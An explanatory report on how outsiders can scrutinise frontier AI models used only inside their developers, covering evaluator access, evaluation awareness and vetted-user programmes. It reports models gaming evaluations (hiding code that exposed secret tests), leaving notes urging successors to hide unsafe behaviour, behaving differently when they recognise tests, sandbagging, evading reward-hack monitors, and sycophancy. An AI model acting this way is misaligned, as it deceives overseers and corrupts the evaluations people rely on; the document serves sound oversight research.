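# Proposals to restore outside scrutiny of frontier AI models used only inside their developers

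## What do outsiders stop learning when a model stays inside its developer?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most sell access to the public. Once a model is on sale, customers use it, researchers test it and journalists report on what goes wrong. Much of what the public knows about AI comes from this use, testing and reporting.

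Developers start using a model well before any release. Internal use, which much of the literature calls internal deployment, means a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not a release ever follows. An internal-only model is in use inside its developer and unavailable to anyone outside. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's staff use its model Claude Mythos Preview for research, training other models, security and building safeguards, in some settings with frequent human involvement and in others without it. The model can do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though it isn't fully reliable.

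The version in use may change as training goes on. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at various points in its training. Anthropic also keeps "helpful only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. Current frontier models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Anthropic's researchers can read it, while its users see automatic summaries.

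The gap between a model's first internal use and its release varies a good deal. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put it at weeks or months, and count at least six weeks between the start of Mythos Preview's internal use and its announcement. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff received an early version on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, found longer gaps for older models. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, for over a year. They could find only a few such cases, because companies publish little about internal use.

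### Six kinds of lost signal

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists what makes a released system visible to regulators: its entry on the market, user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and competitors' scrutiny. Internal use produces none of these, and information leaves the company only when the company chooses to share it. The lost signal is the information that outsiders would have gained from a release. There are six kinds, and a mechanism that restores one may do nothing to restore another.

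Most obviously, outsiders stop learning what the model can do. Anthropic found in its own tests that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Users of that software could not find this out for themselves because they could not try the model.

A released model also receives requests that no test designer thought of, so release shows how it behaves across many users. In arguing for the safety of its earlier models, Anthropic reasons that heavy use after release would have produced warning signs if any of them had been steadily pursuing dangerous goals, and that none appeared. Mythos Preview has only a few outside customers, so it cannot build up a comparable record.

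Outsiders also stop learning how well the model resists attack. Anyone can try to talk a public model past its safeguards, and some developers run bug bounties, which pay people who succeed. Anthropic runs one for the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company said that, because of Mythos Preview's unusual release, the bounty and its intelligence work on attackers would rely on its generally available models. Some of the evidence about the filters therefore comes from models other than Mythos Preview.

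Incidents are easier to hide or miss when the only people affected work for the developer. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, points to a growing number of wrongful-death suits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. Those cases are public because the users' families went to court. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes, based on Anthropic's own account, that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions. Customers weren't using those versions, so they couldn't report the incidents.

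Outsiders judge the pace of AI progress largely by released products, so their estimates lag behind. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that in May 2022 the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November of that year. If the employee was right, public knowledge of frontier capabilities was six months out of date.

The last kind of signal is whether others can check the findings. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI lets outside testers publish their evaluations of a released model without its approval, but results from before release fall under a non-disclosure agreement and need approval. Under these terms, testers of a model that is never released would always need OpenAI's approval to publish.

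### Facts that release never revealed

Even release gave outsiders only a partial view of a model. Customers never saw the training methods, the permissions that a model holds inside the company, or the monitoring of internal agents (models that carry out tasks by acting on computer systems). These must be added to the six categories as a seventh.

Some training errors can be hard for outsiders to discover even when a model is on general release. In reinforcement learning, reward code scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the reward code can read the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the text a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic tries to prevent this, but a technical error let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's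 training episodes. Anthropic does not know how far this affected the model's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were both on general release. Customers could have used either model for a year without discovering the error, because it was in the training setup.

Outsiders also stop learning what a model is permitted to do and how well it is monitored. Mythos Preview works inside Anthropic as an autonomous agent. It has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions considered in the company's risk assessment, though it has no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic also tested the monitors that watch its training runs. They caught about 90% of a set of reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. When Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and rewrite the caught examples over many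 rounds, about 40% of them fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it does not train the model against these monitors.

A replacement for release may therefore reveal more than release did on some points and less on others. Someone who reads training records can find an error like the one above, but still won't know what a large number of users would have run into. It is also hard to give outsiders access to the seventh category. To protect intellectual property, Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its risk update, including several from the parts on training environments and the chain of thought.

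### The argument that risk begins before release

Most developers' safety policies in 2024 centred on tests before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that such tests are not enough. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, accepted that they suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public before its release. Thieves may steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Employees may misuse it. An agent with unintended goals may sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. Tests that take place after internal use has begun come too late to prevent misuse by employees, and METR argued that tests before release do little about theft or agents with unintended goals.

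METR also pointed out that a company can end the risks of internal use by no longer using a model internally, but the trained model remains worth stealing for as long as its weights exist. At a minimum, METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asked for better forecasts of future models' capabilities, stronger security and monitoring, and public policies on how developers handle unreleased models. It wanted developers to keep testing models before release too, which it called probably necessary.

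The primer by Stix and colleagues, written mostly at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and published in April 2025, added an account of developers' incentives. A model that can do the work of AI researchers replaces a developer's scarcest labour, so using it in-house may become worth more than selling access to it. Keeping it off the market also denies it to competitors. The pressure to make it safe is weaker too, because safeguards often reduce capability and there are no customers to complain when they are missing. Stix and colleagues worried most about a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, working on the research that produces its successors. They also worried that a company could gain great economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. They recommended testing for scheming and sharing safety documents with selected officials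 before internal use begins, and setting rules on which staff may use a model and for what.

Much of this was presented as conjecture in 2025, because there was no public evidence on what internal models were allowed to do. Some evidence has since come from Mythos Preview. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for behaviour the developer doesn't intend, before it opened an early version to wide internal use. The model passed, but Anthropic said the most concerning behaviour in the early pilot later appeared during complex internal work, not in the company's evaluations. Anthropic also conceded that it had not known the level of risk when it first put the model to use.

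This supports METR's claim that the danger starts with internal use. It gives less support to the proposal to test earlier, because an early test missed behaviour that the model later showed. A day is a short time, and METR had asked for monitoring as well as tests. But if the worst behaviour appears only in real work, some of the evidence will always come from internal use, which outsiders cannot see without access.

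So far, there is less evidence for Stix and colleagues' forecast about motives. Anthropic said it held Mythos Preview back because attackers could do harm with it, and did not cite competition as a reason.

### Why developers keep models inside

The strongest reason for not releasing a model is the risk of misuse. Mythos Preview can find software flaws for the people who repair them, but the same skill would let an attacker find them first. The Future of Life Institute cites costs of under $50 a run for some working exploits. A developer that withholds a model to give defenders a head start has a good case. Governments may also require a developer to withdraw a model. According to the institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, on national security grounds within days of its public release in June 2026.

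But this reason for limiting who can use the model does not by itself justify silence about it. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, its first for a model without a general release. Some details would help attackers, and the company says it removed such details from its risk update.

Keeping customers out does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. Keeping the model's existence or abilities secret does give some protection, as METR granted, because thieves are less likely to target a model they have not heard of. The risk of theft is therefore a reason not to publish the information that outsiders need.

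Of the reasons for withholding information, commercial secrecy is the hardest for outsiders to assess. Training methods are valuable to competitors. Anthropic says it cut text where the public benefit did not justify how much proprietary information publication would have exposed. The company made that judgement itself, though it said internal reviewers and some external ones would see the full text and comment on the cuts. Readers of the public version cannot tell whether a missing passage held a trade secret or an unwelcome finding.

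### Do outside tests come before broad internal use?

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute took up METR's point in a survey that asked the companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) defines broad deployment as access for many teams for normal use, as distinct from development access, which only the teams testing or developing the model have. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies the institute graded late that year returned the survey.

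Their answers, which the Future of Life Institute published in November, differed widely. OpenAI said its outside tests finished after broad internal deployment, while xAI said all of its outside tests came before broad internal deployment. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said some of its tests came before, namely those for scheming, cyber-offence and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). The institute recorded no timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

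The companies reported these answers themselves, and "after" refers to when the tests were completed, so it includes tests that began early but finished late. xAI's answer, "before", looks the best of the three, but it describes only one model and does not commit the company to doing the same with the next. xAI also did not name its evaluators, and the July 2025 edition of Future of Life Institute (2025) had recorded it as having no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment.

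OpenAI's explanation later changed. In its November 2025 answers, which the Future of Life Institute printed in full, the company said that extra safeguards during development would apply to models at "Critical", the highest level of its safety framework, and that it had no such models. By July 2026 it was again answering "after", but it now accepted that internal deployment deserves attention starting at the lower "High" level of cyber capability. It wrote that a model with such skills might succeed if it tried to copy itself out or sabotage research. OpenAI also described an automated monitor that reads the full record of its internal coding agents, including their chains of thought. The Future of Life Institute still advised the company to assess internal risks before broad internal use.

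Researchers, governments and companies have proposed or tried several ways to give outsiders some of this information back. A developer can let outside evaluators, people or organisations it does not employ, test an unreleased model, and it can extend access to a larger group of vetted users. A company-wide assessment periodically reviews all of a developer's internal AI use, whereas most tests cover one model. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a period, with access to its systems, records or staff. Some governments run their own tests, and laws in California, New York and the European Union require some disclosure about internal use, though they leave gaps. Incident reporting covers what has already gone wrong. Two further proposals would rely less on the developer's goodwill. An inspection right is a legal power to obtain records, access or entry that the developer may not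 refuse. A cleared oversight body has members who may see secret material and who answer to a legislature, court or government on the public's behalf.

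## What can outside evaluators learn by testing an unreleased model?

Outside testing is the most established of these mechanisms. METR measures how much work models can do unaided, Apollo Research looks for deception, and the non-profit SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Two years ago it was unclear whether such testing before release would become common, but Apollo Research calls it largely standard practice in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). It lets outsiders try a model before customers can, which makes it the most direct substitute for release. But the developer decides what evaluators can access and for how long.

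### From agreement to publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company arranges these tests and includes excerpts from its contracts. Evaluators first sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers them payment in money or free use of its models, though some decline it, and says that payment never depends on the results. The contract treats an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, along with anything the evaluator creates by using the model. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would be very old.

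Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators also have secrets to protect, including the test questions they hold back. A developer that saw those questions could train its model on the answers.

Evaluators usually get access through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They often have little time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests and spot obvious problems, but rarely enough to design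 a new test or rerun one that broke.

The evaluator then has to get the model to show its full ability, a step called elicitation. A model working on a long task needs a harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. The same model can finish a task in one harness and fail it in another. A larger computing budget can also improve results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

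Scoring has become harder as models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Evaluators need to read the whole record of an attempt, because an agent may have reached the right result by a forbidden shortcut. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators struggle to inspect so much material, and that the tools they use make mistakes.

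Finally, the developer reviews the draft. OpenAI checks it for confidential information and factual accuracy before approving it. The model's system card usually summarizes the results, and some evaluators also publish a full report.

Outside advice can also change a developer's own work. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them by further training. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review it and changed the training process in response to their comments.

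### What each level of access can show

An evaluator with query-only access can send requests and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too little. A failure proves that the model can fail in that way, but a clean run proves much less, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible requests and may miss one that triggers a failure. Queries are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). The evaluator also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions could correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

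*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit but also describes its advantages. Queries work on any type of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage holds only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which later evidence has put in doubt.

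Evaluators can use a "helpful only" version of a model, which has no refusal training, to tell whether the model lacks the ability to help with a dangerous task or has only been trained to refuse. OpenAI gave biology experts such versions when it tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and asked them to try their own scenarios. This access is especially important for models used internally, because a developer's staff may also work with helpful-only versions.

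The raw chain of thought helps evaluators explain a result. For example, it may show whether a model failed a task deliberately or because it lacked the ability. Access to several checkpoints can also reveal behaviour that appeared during training but was no longer visible by the end.

Access to model internals means access to the weights and to the activations, the numbers a model computes as it works on a request. An evaluator with this access can calculate which inputs will make the model fail, while one who can only send queries has to guess. Further training on a few examples can also bring back harmful abilities that safety training had hidden. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model suspected of telling conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's activations is stronger evidence that it won't flatter in this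 way than finding no flattery in its answers to queries. They acknowledge that the methods for reading activations are imperfect.

None of this shows how the developer made the model. To learn that, evaluators need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which includes training data, code and internal test results. Without it, they would probably miss an error like the one in Mythos Preview's training.

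Deeper access brings a greater risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can reveal details of its design. But an evaluator can run many analyses of a model's internals through a suitable API, or at the developer's offices, without taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly hire from one another.

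In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that went beyond queries and limited documentation. Evaluators have since gained access to chains of thought and to model versions with fewer safeguards. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, still found that access varied from test to test and that evaluators often couldn't verify what developers told them.

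The EU code requires "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels. At the lowest, for minor updates, evaluators can query the model and receive minimal information about it. The middle level, for large jumps in capability, also lets them access some of the model's internals and train it further, and gives them more information. The highest gives them full access to internals and comprehensive information, such as when a deployment decision depends on the result. OpenAI's embedded pilots, announced in November 2026, also offer checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

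### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much results can depend on scoring. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it had fewer safeguards. It also gave METR the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, all the model access was still black-box.

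METR set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the task's secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR scored the attempts in three ways:

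| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

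OpenAI's playbook describes a milder case. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 after human reviewers found cheating among its successes. For Sol, the treatment of cheating changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but those scores came from OpenAI, the company being tested.

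METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had detected incidents and shared them, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. But a monitor that catches clumsy deception may miss careful deception, a problem METR raised itself. It said that if a later model misbehaves much less, a traditional pre-release test could not determine whether training had improved the model's conduct or taught it to avoid detection.

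OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it said that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR could freely publish the parts that relied only on information that had since become public, but an evaluation of an internal-only model might have no such parts.

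### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the files used to grade them and reasoned about the grading criteria.

Experiments suggest that recognizing a test changes how models behave. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3 and counted covert actions, where a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning in another set of runs. Evaluators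 can't do this experiment with ordinary query access, because it requires editing the chain of thought.

Evaluators who read only a model's chain of thought can also miss signs that it is aware of being tested. Anthropic found such signs in Mythos Preview's activations at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to be able to examine activations, train the model further and use any tool for suppressing awareness that the developer's own testers use.

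A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines findings about its behaviour more than findings about its capability. If a model completes a hard task without cheating, it can do the task, whether or not it recognised the test. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because a deceptive model that recognised the test would also behave well. When OpenAI trained o3 against scheming, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warns in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that better recognition of tests may have affected the results.

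A low score on a capability test is less trustworthy than a high one because a model may underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by leading it to believe that high scores could block its deployment or cause its developer to remove the knowledge being tested. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed signs of awareness that this was an alignment test. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 has the tested ability, but weaker evidence that it would never hide it.

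Evaluators disagree on how useful these tests still are. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who warned in an open statement that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions beyond the settings tested. He also thought there was strong evidence that current models don't cheat to pursue any very long-term goal.

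### Are tests of the final checkpoint too late?

Most outside tests use the final or nearly final version of a model. Apollo Research argues that this may be too late to detect scheming. To escape detection at that stage, a scheming model must misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice, and its reasoning must be too obscure for evaluators to tell what it would do in other circumstances. Training could produce both. Halfway through training, a model might write openly about gaming the process, then learn to stop writing about it while keeping the goal.

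Developers can unintentionally train a model to produce reasoning that doesn't alarm them. Suppose staff see alarming reasoning and respond by training the model on more agreeable examples. Each correction may be sensible, but many rounds of correction have this effect. Evaluators can't tell from the final checkpoint how often staff did this.

Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators assess the whole training run. In the simplest assessment, they would test intermediate checkpoints. A more extensive one would inspect the data the model learned from, including the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning. Evaluators could also review the developer's record of what went wrong in training and how staff responded. They could do this work during training, so it need not delay a release the way testing the finished model can.

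There is some evidence that warning signs appear during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes telling later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI found this itself, so it doesn't show that outsiders would have. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that nobody yet knows how to test for it properly, even with perfect access. Apollo hopes to carry out such assessments, so it would benefit from demand for them.

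METR argued in 2025 that tests timed for release can also come too late for the risks of internal use. A model that nobody plans to release has no launch date to prompt a test. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing again whenever a model in training exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, which would avoid this problem.

Tests of the final checkpoint are still worth keeping because staff or customers will use that version, and a dangerous ability may exist only there. An intermediate checkpoint may show a fault that later training fixed. Final tests also let evaluators compare finished models over time with existing methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessments most valuable when a model nears a dangerous capability threshold or when the developer lacks specialist or classified knowledge. Final tests fail mainly when a developer treats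 a clean result as proof that training and internal use were safe.

### AEF-1 and OpenAI's playbook

Evaluators have begun to set standards for their own work. AEF-1, which several organisations have adopted voluntarily, lists minimum operating conditions for an outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote one condition, "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", and point out that the standard doesn't specify which kind of access each test needs. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 also answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

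NPR found an example in SecureBio's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that followed Sol. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, but SecureBio received four and narrowed its assessment. The standard didn't get SecureBio more time, but it let readers see that the evaluation had less time than advised.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing, because each needs a different setup. To find out what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user would have. To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, they should attack as hard as a realistic adversary would.

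OpenAI also wants reports to explain how the evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, sandbagging, faulty tasks and test answers the model had already seen. METR's report on Sol shows why this is useful, since a reader given only the figure of 11.3 hours would have badly misjudged how certain it was. But the playbook doesn't settle how to test for misalignment, where evaluation awareness does the most damage. It also doesn't limit OpenAI's right to approve what evaluators publish.

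### Which lost signals does testing recover?

Outside testing is most useful for learning what a model can do. Even a short test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, though it can rarely rule one out. Testing can also provide some of the evidence that public release would give about how well a model resists attack. In tests of GPT-5.5, specialists at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. But a few experts can't try everything the public would try over months.

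Testing gives some information about the pace of progress if the evaluator publishes soon enough and the measurement is reliable. Sol's range of 11 to more than 270 hours was too wide to help much. A set of test tasks is a poor substitute for observing behaviour across many users, especially when the model recognises the tasks as tests. Evaluators learn about internal incidents only if the developer tells them, as OpenAI told METR. They also rely on the developer's account of its training methods, staff permissions and monitoring, unless it opens its records.

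An outside test also gives the public a second opinion on the model. Other researchers can't check that opinion by repeating the tests while the model stays internal, though they could repeat at least some of them if it were on sale. The developer may also control how much of the evidence they see.

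## Could a larger circle of vetted users replace the missing public?

Developers could open unreleased models to hundreds or thousands of approved researchers and organisations instead of only a handful of evaluators. How much this would help depends on how rare the models' failures are and who the extra users are.

Suppose each conversation with a model has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious failure. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. This is about 5% for 5,000 conversations, and reaching 95% takes about 300,000. A thousand vetted users could reach that total with 300 conversations each, but the public would reach it much faster. ChatGPT had over 100 million weekly users when *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued for more outside testing. If each of them had one conversation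 a week, the failure would occur about 1,000 times a week.

A vetted programme could therefore reach the necessary number of conversations, but they would not be independent. Members of a small expert team tend to share a language, training and ideas about what might go wrong. If their 5,000 tests are 100 ideas, each tried 50 times with small changes, they may reveal little more than 100 independent tests would. The chance of seeing the failure is then about 0.1%.

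Failures can also be concentrated in a small group of users. An overall rate of one in 100,000 could mean that the model fails in one conversation in 100 with one user in 1,000, such as someone who talks to it for hours while in distress. If nobody like that is in the programme, more conversations won't reveal the failures. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses that outsiders found in released models. Some involve languages with little training data, and a team that tested only in English would have missed them.

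The formula understates what experts can find because it treats their tests as random draws. Someone trying to break a safeguard looks for weak points and may need far fewer attempts than random testing would. This skill is less useful for failures that nobody has thought to look for. Someone also has to notice the failure and report it. If users report only one failure in ten, it takes about 3 million conversations to have a 95% chance of hearing about it.

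### Two problems that came to light in public use

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. Automated tests generally looked good. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. Some expert testers on OpenAI's staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

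The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

The failure was not rare, so the arithmetic above doesn't explain why OpenAI missed it. Users in the A/B test probably met the same behaviour, but the company was measuring whether they liked the answers. OpenAI thinks part of the cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also used such ratings, so it had the same weakness. A larger group of vetted users would have helped only if they could describe problems in their own words and OpenAI had acted on what they wrote. OpenAI has since said it will sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested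 users give direct feedback before launch.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case from the following year that offers evidence on both sides. It traces a model habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. It later found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". A training reward meant for that personality had favoured responses that mentioned the creatures, and the habit had spread to responses without it. Testers who never chose the Nerdy personality would have missed most of the evidence.

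However, employees noticed the goblins immediately when OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5 in its coding tool. They already knew about the habit by then, so this is weaker evidence that staff would spot a new one. The goblins do little harm, but the same process could spread a more harmful habit.

### Limited releases to partners

The best-known circle of vetted users began with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

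These partners gave the model real work, which evaluators find hard to imitate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the latest Mythos and its public counterpart were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion of being evaluated. A company scanning its own code gives the model less reason to suspect a test.

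But Glasswing was set up to learn about software flaws, and its publication plans reflected that. Partners would share information and best practices with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on the lessons learned and the fixes it could disclose. Nobody in the programme used the model for homework, companionship or medical worries. Each partner also saw only its own sessions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out a default 30-day data retention period for safety monitoring, which lets Anthropic, but not outsiders, look for patterns across customers.

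In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into an expanded programme with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these conditions:

| Tier | Who may apply | Typical work | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking for flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
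| Specialized | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Up to 25 |

Independent researchers can now join the programme, but only at the lowest tier and only for security work. Approval relaxes the cyber safeguards but not those for biology. Someone who wants to study whether the model flatters or manipulates people cannot get access through this programme. Members may search for software flaws independently and disclose them in coordination with the software's maintainers. The guide does not cover publishing findings about Claude itself. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

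Ordinary users have also regained some access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted users. This arrangement recovers far more of the lost information about everyday behaviour than Glasswing could. It leaves a gap in cybersecurity and biology, where the dangers are greatest, because an older model answers the requests that Fable blocks. Mythos Preview had no public version, and neither does a model used only inside its developer.

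OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also refuses some cyber requests, and the company gives approved security professionals more cyber capabilities through its Daybreak programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes two tiers, Blue and Red. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, Red customers use advanced or non-public models to simulate attacks. A limited number of them were the first to receive GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI says outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks. OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of professionals, so a programme of this size is feasible. Like Glasswing, though, it draws on a single profession. The findings OpenAI announced with the model were flaws in other people's software, including at least 81 in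 the Firefox browser.

### Researcher-access programmes

Some developers give selected researchers cheaper or deeper access to their models than ordinary customers get. The companies usually decide who gets in, and they have a reason to prefer friendly critics. Longpre and colleagues found that applicants often heard nothing when a company rejected them, and that many researchers believed contacts at OpenAI improved their chances. They based this on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, and acknowledged that the sample was imperfect.

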